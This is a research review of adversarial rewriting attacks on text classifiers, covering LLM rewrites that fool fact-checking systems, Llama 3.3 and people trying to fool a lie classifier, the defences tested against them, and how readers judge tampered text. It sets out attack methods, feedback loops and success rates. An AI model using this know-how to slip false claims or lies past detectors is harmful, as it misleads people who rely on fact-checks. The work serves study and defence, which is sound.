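Language models make text more predictable and harder to read when they rewrite it, even without instructions to deceive. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), three models rewrote personal narratives after a general request. Perplexity fell from 22.8 to 17.7 with GPT-5.4, 20.7 with Claude Sonnet and 21.8 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024), models rewrote texts to sound more or less persuasive, and Flesch Reading Ease fell from 68.1 to 51.2. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) also found that articles became harder to read when a model revised them.

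*The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) found that model-written text was more predictable from its context than human text, but used longer and rarer words and had a higher predicted reading time per word. Predictable words should be faster to read, so the longer, rarer words seem to have outweighed that advantage.

The fall in readability may therefore come mainly from how GPT-4o writes. Nearly any rewrite fools ClaimBuster, so the rewrites that succeed against it should be close to a random sample of what the attacker produces, and they score 21 points below the originals. Compared with these, the rewrites that fooled Sonar, the hardest system, are no harder to read, and those that fooled ICL and Verifact score only about 4 points lower. If difficult language fooled the stronger systems, we would expect a larger difference.

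The attacker's first instructions also asked for subtle complications, so some of the difficulty was requested. Bethany and colleagues say these features are only correlated with success. They compared successful rewrites with the originals but not with failed rewrites, which may have been just as hard to read. A further experiment could test the link by having the attacker write plain and complicated versions of the same claims and comparing their success rates.

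### Hedged claims may be different claims

Hedging could also help the attack by making a false claim true. One original claim was that unnamed people had passed flu off as COVID-19 and would do the same with monkeypox and shingles. The successful rewrite begins "There is a narrative suggesting that". Such a narrative does exist, so a fact-checker could reasonably label the rewrite "true". In another example, a law that "barred" sheriffs from having military equipment became a proposal that they "should be restricted" from having it.

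*CAMOUFLAGE* lists nine successful rewrites. Two, including the one about vaccines, keep essentially the whole claim. The other seven weaken or alter it to some degree, although several are arguably fair paraphrases. The examples may not be typical, but all nine passed the four checks.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of problem occurs in similar attacks. GPT-4.1 and the smaller Mistral-7B rewrote 400 false claims in five ways, without feedback from the victim. A program splits each claim into small facts, including dates, quantities and other conditions. A rewrite is valid only if every original fact can still be recovered from it. For example, one claim wrongly dated a 2007 film to 2010. Mistral's rewrite gave the correct year, so it was not a valid attack.

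The table shows some of the results against two victim models, fine-tuned versions of Gemma 7B and BERT. The middle columns include only the successes that pass a similarity filter or a perplexity filter.

| Rewriter and method | Victim | All successes | Similar enough | Low perplexity | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, removing details | Gemma | 78.40% | 32.00% | 48.00% | 0.27% |
| GPT-4.1, removing details | Gemma | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
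| GPT-4.1, conversational style | Gemma | 17.07% | 16.80% | 12.53% | 2.40% |
| Mistral, complex claims | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |
| GPT-4.1, complex claims | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 56.19% | 51.66% |

Removing details is the worst case because a claim without its false detail is no longer false. But in the last two rows, the same method produces mostly valid rewrites with one model and mostly invalid ones with another. Mistral has the higher raw success rate, but GPT-4.1 has more than three times as many valid successes. The similarity and perplexity filters would not have detected this difference in validity.

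Bethany and colleagues' checks are stricter than a similarity filter because GPT-4o also has to confirm that the central claim is unchanged, but it's doubtful that this is enough. Cen and colleagues didn't score those rewrites, but when they had a program judge the validity of other rewrites directly, human annotators rejected about 40% of the ones it accepted. They rejected about 19% with the full method, which splits the claim into facts first.

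They also asked GPT-4.1 to repair 40 invalid successes by restoring what the rewrite had lost. All 40 then passed the validity test, but only 9 still changed the victim model's label. The change in meaning had apparently caused the label change in most of the 40 cases.

### Simplifying claims before checking them

Because the rewrites were hard to read, Bethany and colleagues tried having GPT-4o simplify each one before it went to the fact-checker. They instructed it to keep the exact meaning, use plain language and remove unnecessary complexity and ambiguous qualifiers.

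| | ICL | Verifact | Sonar | ClaimBuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the defence | 30.35% | 40.34% | 19.95% | 97.02% |
| Success with the defence | 10.57% | 20.77% | 10.43% | 58.28% |
| Flesch Reading Ease before simplifying | 39.91 | 39.58 | 43.28 | 43.48 |
| Flesch Reading Ease after simplifying | 52.91 | 53.31 | 54.96 | 55.67 |

Attack success fell by about two thirds on ICL and by about half on Verifact and Sonar. However, the attacker had no chance to adapt, because Bethany and colleagues simplified rewrites that had already fooled the undefended systems. A real attacker would query the defended system and revise its prompt according to the answers. The attack needs only labels, so it could do this without changes.

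Some of the defence's successes may also be due to chance. The attack tries up to ten rewrites and keeps the one that happened to fool the system. If the system's answers vary, submitting that rewrite again would sometimes produce the correct label even without a defence. A fair test would compare simplification with a repeated query and with an ordinary paraphrase.

Bethany and colleagues also didn't measure accuracy on unaltered claims, so we don't know how much the defence might lower it. The drop could be considerable, because honest claims contain qualifiers too. If the simplifier turned "this drug may prevent strokes" into "this drug prevents strokes", a true claim could become false. Anschütz, Mosca and Groh (2024), in *Simpler becomes Harder*, tested 11 classifiers on texts and simplified versions of them, and found that simplifying often changed the predicted label. They estimate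 that an attacker could fool classifiers by simplifying text, with success rates of up to 50%.

An earlier rewriting defence went through a more demanding test. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) trained a T5 model called ATINTER to undo TextFooler's changes. The training data paired the text at every stage of an attack, from the first swapped word to the last, with the original. It also paired unaltered text with itself, to teach the model to leave normal input alone.

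On film reviews, ATINTER reduced TextFooler's success rate from 95.2% to 76.0%, while lowering a BERT classifier's accuracy on unaltered text only from 92.4% to 92.0%. Simplification achieved a much larger reduction on ICL, but TextFooler attacked the defended system with no limit on queries, so it could search for changes that survived the rewriting. Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks designed specifically to mislead ATINTER.

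Larger versions of the ATINTER defence worked better. Averaged over five attacks, the share of texts that withstood the attack rose from 21.9% with 60 million parameters to 45.9% with 3 billion. But the standard 220-million-parameter version hardly helped against BAE, which takes its replacement words from a language model. BAE failed on 33.9% of film reviews without the defence and 34.2% with it. A defence trained to reverse clumsy synonyms may have little to correct when the replacements already fit the sentence, and it would probably have even less to correct in a rewrite by GPT-4o.

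*Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) compares ATINTER with newer defences that reword the input, for example by summarising it or translating it into another language and back. The newer defences did better than ATINTER against four attacks that swap words or characters. Summarising removed the most adversarial changes but sometimes reduced accuracy on unaltered text.

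## People and a language model attacking the same lie classifier

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had people and a language model try to mislead the same classifier, which labels short personal stories as truthful or made up. The preregistered experiment, whose hypotheses and analysis plan were published in advance, included a plain-paraphrase control, which PromptAttack and the attack on fact-checking systems both lacked.

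### People against word-substitution attacks

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) ran an earlier contest, described in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*. They recruited 43 people online to attack a sentiment classifier by changing single words in 170 film reviews. After each change, the participants saw the classifier's new label and confidence. Four algorithms attacked the same reviews, including SememePSO, which runs a very long search through words that share units of meaning with the original. Other people then judged whether each altered review kept its sentiment.

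| Attacker | Success rate | Successes that kept the sentiment | Queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 11 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 |

People needed very few queries, but four in ten of their successful attacks changed the review's sentiment. Multiplying the first two columns gives a valid success rate of about 28% for people and 92% for TextFooler. The table contradicts Pfründer and colleagues' summary of this study, which says that human edits stayed valid more often.

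The count of 11 queries also makes the participants look a little more efficient than they were. Their screen highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's confidence, and the count leaves out the queries needed to find those words, while TextFooler's total includes such queries.

*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) found that, in the valid rewrites, people chose more common words than the algorithms did and replaced sentiment words somewhat more often. Their substitutes were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of most algorithms. People might find a lie classifier harder to fool, because most of them know which words make a review sound positive but are much worse at naming what gives a lie away.

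### The stories and the rules

The stories came from Hippocorpus, a public collection. Some participants described an event from the past six months and summarised it in two or three sentences. Others received only the summary and made up a story about the event. Pfründer and colleagues shortened the stories to about 500 characters and fine-tuned ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, to tell the real accounts from the invented ones. It classified about 78% of the 505 test stories correctly, which is typical of the field. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled results from 3,653 lie classifiers and estimated an average accuracy of 74.4%.

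The attackers worked only on the 262 test stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. A trivial edit can flip the label of a story that starts at 55% confidence, so including such stories would have made the attacks hard to compare.

Each of 330 people attacked one story. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters and a zero-shot prompt, also made 330 attacks. Both were told to make a truthful story appear deceptive or a deceptive one appear truthful, keep its core facts, write naturally and stay within 20 words of the original length. They had up to ten attempts per story. After each attempt, they received the classifier's label and confidence for that version and all earlier ones, and the attack ended as soon as the label flipped.

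Pfründer and colleagues then excluded:

- 52 of the model's attacks, because at least one rewrite was too short
- 37 people who failed attention checks
- the 70 human rewrites that raters found least consistent with the story's summary

After exclusions, 501 attack sequences remained, 223 by people and 278 by the model, where a sequence is all the attempts on one story. Excluding sequences for breaking the length rule may have raised the model's success rate, because a failing attack runs to ten attempts and so has more chances to break the rule. People's sequences could not be excluded for this reason, because their interface rejected rewrites of the wrong length.

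### Success by direction

| Attacker | Lies labelled truthful | Truths labelled deceptive | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 52.7% | 52.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.6% | 4.2% | 54.0% |

The two attackers have similar overall success rates (last column), but the model's rate depends heavily on the mix of stories because it succeeded on 145 of 160 lies and only 5 of 118 truths. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its overall rate would have been about 47%, lower than people's. The first two columns also matter separately, because an attacker may want only to get a false insurance claim believed (first column) or only to discredit an honest witness (second column).

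The 90.6% is probably somewhat too high because of the excluded sequences. But if the model had failed on every excluded lie, its success rate on lies would still have been about 76%, well above people's rate.

The direction also matters for how much the attacks damaged the classifier. Pfründer and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen truth a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). They had predicted that both attackers would reduce AUC to chance, but it was 0.59 after the human attacks and 0.77 after the model's. Accuracy was similar, at 48% and 46%. Llama's rewrites raised the lies' scores enough to change their labels, but the truths mostly still scored higher. A defender could therefore undo some of the model's attack by requiring a higher score before accepting a story as true.

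The paper compares these values with an AUC of 0.86 before the attacks, but that figure comes from all 505 test stories. Among the stories chosen for attack, the classifier had given every true story a truthfulness score of at least 80% and every false one at most 20%, so the starting AUC was 1 and both attacks lowered the AUC by more than the comparison suggests.

### How many attempts it took

With lies, the model needed an average of 2.4 attempts to reach its largest drop in the classifier's confidence, and people needed 4.2. With truths, the averages were 3.9 and 4.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

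An attacker may reach its best result in few attempts because it stops improving early, not because it is efficient. Qwen 3, another model that Pfründer and colleagues tried, reached its best result on truths after only 2.7 attempts, but had lowered the classifier's confidence by only 17 points on average. Among attacks that flipped the label, Llama first did so after 2.0 attempts and people after 3.3. Nearly all of Llama's successes were on lies, which were easier to flip, and the gap was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for whether the attack targeted a lie or a truth.

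Like Llama, Qwen 3 and Gemma 4 were less effective on truths than on lies. Llama lowered the classifier's confidence by 60 points on lies and 10 on truths, Gemma 4 by 46 and 10, and Qwen 3 by 35 and 17. Pfründer and colleagues chose Llama for the main comparison because it performed best, so they were comparing the best of three models with ordinary, unselected people.

### What an ordinary paraphrase does

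The prompt for the plain-paraphrase control asked Llama 3.3 to reword the same stories with the same care for meaning, grammar and length, but didn't mention lies, truth or a classifier.

| Prompt | Attempts | Lies labelled truthful | Truths labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 1 | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 53.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with feedback | Up to 10 | 90.6% | 4.2% |

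On the first attempt, the adversarial prompt's success rate was 18.4 points higher than that of a plain paraphrase, which was about two thirds as successful. The paraphrase lowered the victim classifier's confidence in lies by 32 points on average, compared with 45 for the adversarial prompt.

The rise from 53.8% to 90.6% came from the later attempts. Some of it may be due to the feedback and some to simply having more tries. The control can't separate these, because it had only one attempt per story. If ten plain paraphrases of a story each had an independent 35.4% chance of success, at least one would succeed on

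1 − (1 − 0.354)^10 = 98.7%

of lies. This is too optimistic, because some stories resist every rewording. The same calculation for the adversarial prompt gives over 99.9%, and the real figure was 90.6%. Still, ten plain paraphrases would surely have fooled the victim on far more than 35.4% of lies, and might have come close to the full attack. A control with ten attempts would be cheap to run and would show how much the adversarial prompt and the feedback really add.

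There was no control group of people who reworded the stories without trying to fool anything, so it's unclear how much of the human participants' 52% came from rewording alone.

The 35.4% may be the study's most worrying number for anyone thinking of using such a classifier. A liar who asks a language model to tidy up a statement has a fair chance of getting it past this classifier without knowing the classifier exists. Pfründer and colleagues suggest translating or summarising a statement might have the same effect.

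Other classifiers are much less sensitive to paraphrase. Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, had three language models paraphrase real and fake news and tested 17 classifiers on the results. On news about COVID-19, paraphrasing by GPT lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and paraphrasing by Pegasus, an older model, lowered it by 3 to 7. On political statements with six possible labels, where accuracy was only 20% to 30% before paraphrasing, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell. These are changes in overall accuracy, not success rates, but they are far too small to be consistent with a third of confidently detected fakes being classified as real after paraphrasing.

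Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, tested 11 models that judge whether a table or figure supports a scientific claim. Correcting a claim's grammar or improving its flow hardly affected their accuracy. But when the rewriting model was asked for a more cautious tone, all 11 models became 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to accept a claim, whether or not the evidence supported it. Rewording affects the lie classifier much more, which may well be because it has only the wording of the story to judge, while these models can check a claim against a table or figure.

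### Regression to the mean

Some of the fall in confidence is regression to the mean and would have happened after any change to the text. The victim's confidence in a story depends partly on accidents of wording. Pfründer and colleagues chose only stories with at least 80% confidence, so the accidents in them had mostly favoured the correct label. A rewrite replaces these accidents with new ones, so confidence should fall on average even if the attacker has no skill.

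It can't be the whole explanation, because it should affect truths as well as lies. Plain paraphrasing lowered the victim's confidence in truths by only 1 point, compared with 32 for lies. One way to reconcile the two is to suppose that rewording has two effects: it pulls every story towards 50% by some amount r, and pushes every story towards "truthful" by some amount s. On lies the effects add up, and on truths they work against each other:

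r + s = 32 and r − s = 1

The solution is r = 16.5 and s = 15.5, so regression to the mean might account for about half of the fall on lies. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both effects are equally strong for lies and truths, even though a truth that starts at 97% has little room to rise.

The comparison between the plain and adversarial prompts is more reliable, because both started from mostly the same stories and regression to the mean should affect them equally. The selection also made labels harder to flip in one respect, since attackers had to lower the classifier's confidence by at least 30 points.

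### Harder to read

Llama's rewrites were much harder to read than the originals. Flesch Reading Ease fell by 32 points when Llama rewrote lies and 38 when it rewrote truths, compared with 13 and 6 when people rewrote them. The drops for Llama were also larger than the 21 to 25 points in the attack on fact-checking systems.

People and Llama also made the text harder to read in different ways. Llama increased the average word length by 0.26 syllables. The Flesch formula multiplies that by 84.6, so longer words account for about 22 points of Llama's average fall of 35, and longer sentences account for the rest. People mostly joined short sentences together. They increased the average word length by only 0.03 syllables, which accounts for 2 or 3 points of their average fall of 10.

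As with GPT-4o's rewrites of claims, the difficulty probably comes from how the model writes, because Llama changed the text by about the same amount in both directions. A simple statistical model using 30 features of the text distinguished Llama's rewrites from the originals without error on 114 test texts, but was right only 70% of the time for human rewrites. Detecting Llama's style wouldn't be a very good defence, since honest people also ask language models to improve their writing.

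### Did the stories keep their meaning?

A separate group of 349 people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically each text followed from the summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites averaged 3.66 and the originals 3.56, a difference that could be due to chance. Human rewrites averaged 3.15.

Pfründer and colleagues then removed the lowest-rated human rewrites, one at a time, until there was no longer strong statistical evidence that the remaining ones differed from the originals. They removed 70 of the 293. This procedure makes the group averages similar but sets no minimum rating for individual rewrites. A poorly rated rewrite by Llama stayed in the data because Llama's average was high.

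Counting the 70 invalid rewrites as failed attacks, instead of removing them, would have lowered people's overall success rate to 117 out of 293, or 40%. The model's rate might also fall if its rewrites were checked individually.

The ratings are decent evidence that Llama's rewrites still described the same events. They are much weaker evidence that the details stayed the same, because the raters never compared a rewrite with its original. In one published summary, a family moved house and got a new dog that brought them joy but still has a lot to learn. A rewrite could change the dog's breed, the month of the move or the reason for it, and still follow from that summary.

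This weakness matters less than usual for lies, because the true label depends on whether the writer lived through the event, and rewording can't change that. But if an attacker makes a true story look false by adding an invented detail, the story becomes partly false, and the classifier's "deceptive" label is partly correct. People's 52.2% success rate on truths therefore needs a closer check than Llama's 90.6% on lies.

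### Truthful by default, or just polished?

Pfründer and colleagues think that language models default to truthful-sounding language. They draw on reality monitoring, the theory that memories of real events contain more sensory and contextual detail, and fewer traces of reasoning, than memories of invented events. They scored each text by adding up words for perception, place, movement, time and emotion, and subtracting words for thinking. People raised this score by 0.8 when rewriting lies and lowered it by 3.0 when rewriting truths. Llama raised it by 2.3 for lies and 2.6 for truths.

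On this view, people have a working sense of what lies sound like, even if they can't describe it. The model lacks this sense, perhaps because its training rewarded honest and helpful answers and treated dishonesty as factual error. When asked to make a truth sound like a lie, it can therefore only produce text that sounds truthful.

The total score rose mainly because Llama added emotional words, most of them positive, and removed words for thinking. Its rewrite of a story about breakfast with a niece, for example, ends with a "perfect day" and "lasting memories". But Llama's rewrites also contained fewer words for place, movement and time than the originals, and fewer named times and quantities, which according to the theory should make a story sound less truthful.

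An alternative explanation is that this particular classifier treats polished prose as truthful. Llama polishes whatever it rewrites, so lies get reclassified as truthful and truths keep their label. The plain-paraphrase control fits this explanation, since the same pattern appeared when the prompt didn't mention deception. Llama's edits also differed from people's most in word length and readability, and far more than in the reality-monitoring score. But polish can't be the only thing the classifier responds to. When one participant rewrote the breakfast story in a rambling, casual style with missing capitals, the classifier went from 84% confidence that it was a lie to 78% confidence that it was true. After Llama's tidy first attempt, the classifier was still 50.4% confident that the story was a lie.

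Pfründer and colleagues also appeal to truth-default theory, according to which people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious. A classifier would likewise default to "truthful" once a rewrite removed the suspicious signs. This seems doubtful for ModernBERT. On unaltered test stories, it leaned slightly towards "deceptive", recognising 83% of lies and 73% of truths. On a collection of written opinions, it labelled over 90% of both truths and lies as deceptive. People were nearly equally successful at making lies look truthful and truths look deceptive, which doesn't suggest a strong default either.

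The experiment can't settle the matter because it tested only one classifier, and a rather narrow one. Outside Hippocorpus, ModernBERT correctly classified 57% of hotel reviews, 59% of courtroom statements, 56% of stated intentions and 51% of opinions, when guessing would get about 50% right. What it learned from Hippocorpus therefore barely applies to other lies. People who fooled it had found out what this classifier responds to, possibly with the help of up to ten rounds of feedback, but they may not have known how liars talk. Pfründer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest attacking several classifiers trained on different data.

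Some evidence already suggests that an attack's success depends heavily on which classifier it targets. *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere, 2025) used the full-length versions of the same test stories. GPT-4-turbo rewrote each lie once to make it seem truthful to human readers. A fine-tuned FLAN-T5 classifier recognised 80% of the original lies and 65% of the rewritten ones. A simpler classifier, which counts words and short phrases, recognised 80% of the originals and 81% of the rewritten ones.

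The simpler classifier was easy to fool once the attacker knew how it worked. Kleinberg and colleagues gave GPT-4o the ten word stems and phrases that most influenced its classifications, such as "ago", "year" and "recent", along with its confidence score for each story. The share of lies the classifier detected fell to 55%. It was still 77% when GPT-4o aimed its rewrites at human readers instead.

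Some classifiers are more likely to call a text fake if a language model wrote or paraphrased it. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained fake-news classifiers on real news written by people and fake news written by both people and ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the classifiers caught 98% to 100% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 56% to 78% of those written by people. They also did much worse on real news that ChatGPT had paraphrased, often calling it fake. They had apparently learned to treat ChatGPT's style as a sign of fake news, because every ChatGPT text in their training data was false.

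A model that polishes everything would probably find it easy to pass truths off as lies against a classifier like that, the reverse of what Llama did. Adding paraphrased real news to the training data reduced the bias. Pfründer and colleagues could similarly retrain the lie classifier on paraphrased lies and truths, so that polish no longer predicts the label, and then repeat the attack. If Llama's advantage on lies disappeared, the polished-prose explanation would look much stronger.

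## Whether readers notice that a text has been altered

Someone who reads a fake review or a phishing email sees only the rewritten text. If that text looks as though a program has tampered with it, the attack fails on that reader even when it gets past the classifier. Morris and colleagues called the requirement that a rewrite not look tampered with "non-suspicion" and measured it with a yes-or-no question. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) used a rating scale instead.

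### How suspicion differs from grammar and meaning

Researchers who attack image classifiers often aim for changes that people can't see even when the original and altered pictures are side by side. That goal makes little sense for text, because anyone who compares two different sentences can see the difference. An altered text can still avoid suspicion if a reader who sees only that version doesn't think it has been changed.

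Tonni and colleagues give the example of a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack changes "graced" to "gaced", while TextFooler changes the phrase to "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike". The typo is obvious, but people often make typos. Hardly anyone would write the TextFooler version, even though it has no misspellings and several of its new words are near-synonyms of the originals.

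Morris and colleagues use a line by Shakespeare to show that whether readers suspect a change is separate from whether the text is grammatical or keeps its meaning. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is grammatical and keeps the meaning, but it mixes language from different centuries, so a reader may suspect a change. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, but a reader who didn't know the poem would have no reason to suspect it. Suspicion also depends on the setting, since a sentence that looks normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper.

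### Ratings of 3,015 film reviews

Tonni and colleagues took 603 short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes and altered each with four attacks on a BERT sentiment classifier. One of these, the Pruthi attack, adds, deletes and swaps letters. The other three replace words. They are TextFooler, BAE, and a faster version of the genetic algorithm that Morris and colleagues compared with TextFooler.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated 3,015 texts on a scale from 1 (very confident that a person wrote the text with no computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it), with 3 meaning uncertain. They knew that a program had changed some of the texts, but not how many. Each batch contained equal numbers of the five kinds of text and never two versions of the same review. 2,700 texts received one rating and 315 received three. The paper doesn't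 give the number of workers.

| Text | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.05 | 17% | 0.50 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2.23 | 22% | 0.59 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 | 21% | 0.61 |
| Pruthi (letters) | 2.55 | 30% | 0.64 |
| BAE | 2.68 | 35% | 0.71 |

Every average is below 3, so readers leaned towards "human" even for the attack that raised the most suspicion. The gaps of about 0.2 between unaltered reviews and the two least suspicious attacks narrowly missed statistical significance. Pruthi and BAE clearly raised more suspicion. On average, letter changes looked more suspicious than TextFooler's synonyms, the reverse of the "gaced" example. This is probably because the Pruthi attack could alter up to half the words in a review, and several typos in one sentence look less accidental than one.

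The last column measures how far the three raters of a text were from their median:

δ = average over texts of (sum of |rating − median| ÷ 3)

The disagreement measure is 0 if all three raters always agree, and 1.33 if they always disagree as much as possible. The overall value was 0.61, which Tonni and colleagues interpret as meaning that the task is difficult but people still share some intuition about it. They share only a little, since three raters who picked scores at random, with the same overall frequencies, would average about 0.70. One person's rating of one text is therefore very unreliable. The averages in the table are much more reliable, with standard errors of about 0.05, because errors in hundreds of ratings mostly cancel out.

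In a smaller survey with 750 ratings, Tonni and colleagues truthfully told the workers that most of the texts were computer-altered. The order of the five kinds stayed the same. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered texts and rose more, from 2.05 to 2.42, for unaltered ones. The warning seems to have made the workers more suspicious of all the texts but no better at spotting alterations.

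### Two earlier studies with a yes-or-no question

Morris and colleagues showed judges an equal mix of real film reviews and versions altered by TextFooler, and asked them to label each one "real" or "computer-altered". The judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They would get that score if they recognised about 38% of the texts with certainty and guessed the rest. Stricter limits on changes to meaning and grammar made most of TextFooler's attacks fail and lowered the judges' accuracy to 58.8%, which is equivalent to recognising about 18% of the texts.

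Ten people judged each text, and Tonni and colleagues list some of the votes. Nine of the ten thought a human had written a rewrite that only changed "special" to "singular". Judges split evenly on an unaltered review of "a formula family tearjerker told with a heavy irish brogue".

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a much larger survey for *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, with 378 people and nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts were reviews of films, restaurants and other services, at most 50 words long. Each person first saw five altered and five unaltered texts, one at a time, and answered questions about their sentiment, grammar and clarity, and about whether a computer had altered them.

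Readers gave the true sentiment label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They judged 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. If an attack has to deceive readers as well as the classifier, readers must both give the altered text its true label and believe it is unaltered. At most 39.67% of the altered texts met both conditions, because readers judged the rest to be computer-altered.

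The table compares the attacks that appear in both surveys:

| Text | True sentiment recognised (Dyrmishi) | Judged computer-altered (Dyrmishi) | Average rating (Tonni) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% | 2.05 |
| Genetic algorithm | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.24 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 2.68 |

Readers found BAE's texts more suspicious than TextFooler's in one survey and less suspicious in the other, and Tonni and colleagues don't know why. In the larger survey, BAE's texts looked more natural than TextFooler's, but readers recognised the true sentiment only slightly more than half the time. BAE picks words that fit the context, and these can include words with the opposite meaning. Other fluent attacks may have the same problem.

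The overall level of suspicion also differs a lot. Tonni and colleagues' workers gave a 4 or 5 to only 27% of altered texts, compared with 60.33% judged suspicious in the larger survey. Tonni and colleagues suggest reconciling the figures by counting every rating except 1 as suspicion, which raises theirs to 71%. But that count also makes 61% of their unaltered reviews suspicious, compared with 21.43% in the larger survey, so the results still don't really match. The choice of texts is a better explanation. Wherever an attack allowed it, Dyrmishi and colleagues included as many texts with 35–40% of the words changed as texts with few changes, and suspicion rose with the number of changed words. Their participants had also just answered questions about grammar and clarity, which may have made them read more critically.

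### Unclear meaning and bad grammar

Readers judged 86.8% of the altered texts they called "not clear" to be computer-altered, compared with 25.5% of those they called "very clear".

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that readers were less suspicious of texts in which they noticed grammatical errors (44.6%) than of texts in which they noticed none (73.0%), and conclude that visible errors don't explain suspicion. The two percentages are probably swapped. The questionnaire asked whether the text respects grammar rules, so "yes" means that the reader saw no errors, but the analysis seems to treat "yes" as meaning errors.

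Two other odd results would make sense if the answers were reversed. First, the attacks with the most reported errors when readers saw only the altered texts mostly had the fewest added errors when readers also saw the originals (a correlation of about −0.91 across the nine attacks). Second, readers appeared to find fewer errors as an attack changed more words, while an automatic grammar checker found more. If the answers are reversed, bad grammar does make readers suspicious, as one would expect.

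### Predicting suspicion from the text

Tonni and colleagues trained several programs to predict the ratings and tested them on the 315 texts with three ratings each, using the median as the correct answer. A BERT model that read only the text reached a correlation of 0.396 with people's ratings. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.456 using 322 numerical features. Averaging the two predictions gave the best correlation, 0.515, which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The ratings are so noisy that no program could predict them very well.

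The 322 features were the share of words changed, 300 numbers summarising the words' meanings, 18 scores from programs that detect adversarial text, two grammar scores, and GPT-4's suspicion rating from 1 to 5. Perplexity was not among them, so the study can't show whether it would have been enough. Nobody tested the grammar scores alone, but they don't seem to have helped much, since using one alongside GPT-4's rating lowered the correlation for three of four models.

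GPT-4's rating was the most useful addition in a comparison of smaller feature sets. It raised one model's correlation from 0.336 with text alone to 0.407, but made almost no difference to another's and lowered those of the other two. GPT-4 also made some mistakes when judging texts by itself. It gave a 4 to a genuine review that predicted viewers "yawning with admiration", mistaking the joke for tampering because people don't usually yawn at what they admire. It gave only a 1 to TextFooler's "frighteningly plaintive assembly of imagery".

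Measures of similarity to the original hardly predicted readers' suspicion that a text had been altered. The correlation with suspicion was −0.09 for BERTScore and −0.14 for BLEURT, the similarity measure used in the BODEGA score. A rewrite can therefore score well on both and still look odd, although noise in the ratings would weaken any correlation.

The combined program's agreement with people's ratings also varied widely between types of text. The correlation was 0.50 for unaltered reviews, 0.37 for reviews altered by TextFooler and only 0.15 for those altered by BAE, the attack that takes its words from a language model.

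### Adding suspicion to the attack

In a small demonstration, Tonni and colleagues changed TextFooler to accept only versions with a predicted suspicion score of at most 2.5. They started from 61 TextFooler texts above that limit, and the new constraint lowered the predicted score for 42 of them (69%, though they report 80.3%). They then excluded versions whose predicted scores were implausibly low compared with the original's, leaving 23 for people to judge.

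Five workers compared the two versions of each text and chose the one that seemed human-written. The majority chose the constrained version in 18 of the 23 cases, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.011). The average score in separate ratings fell from 2.61 to 2.26, about the level of an ordinary TextFooler text. The constraint therefore improved the worst cases but did not make them look like unaltered reviews. One constrained version still contains the phrase "seems to undertaken silent image representation", describing a director.

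The study doesn't report how the constraint affected the attack success rate. The closest figure is that the program could not reduce the predicted suspicion of 19 of the 61 texts. If the program found no acceptable version of those 19, the constraint turned about 31% of the successful attacks in this group into failures. The stricter rules of Morris and colleagues reduced attack success far more, but they also required the altered text to keep its meaning, which neither of the two new surveys checked.

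### Fluent rewrites remain largely untested

All these ratings are for texts in which a program changed letters or single words, so they don't show how readers judge a fluent rewrite by a language model. Tonni and colleagues left out paraphrase attacks, partly because the software they used had none, and list this as a key limitation. They think such attacks might look more human, but cite an earlier phrase-level attack whose texts people rated as less grammatical than human writing.

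Some of the oddness probably comes from the restriction to single words. Mozes and colleagues found that when people attacked film reviews by swapping words, the results were about as natural and grammatical as those of the automatic attacks. If people can't write natural sentences under that restriction, a model that can rewrite whole sentences should have an advantage. TREPAT's blind comparison doesn't settle this, because the judges chose only which of two attacked texts looked more authentic.

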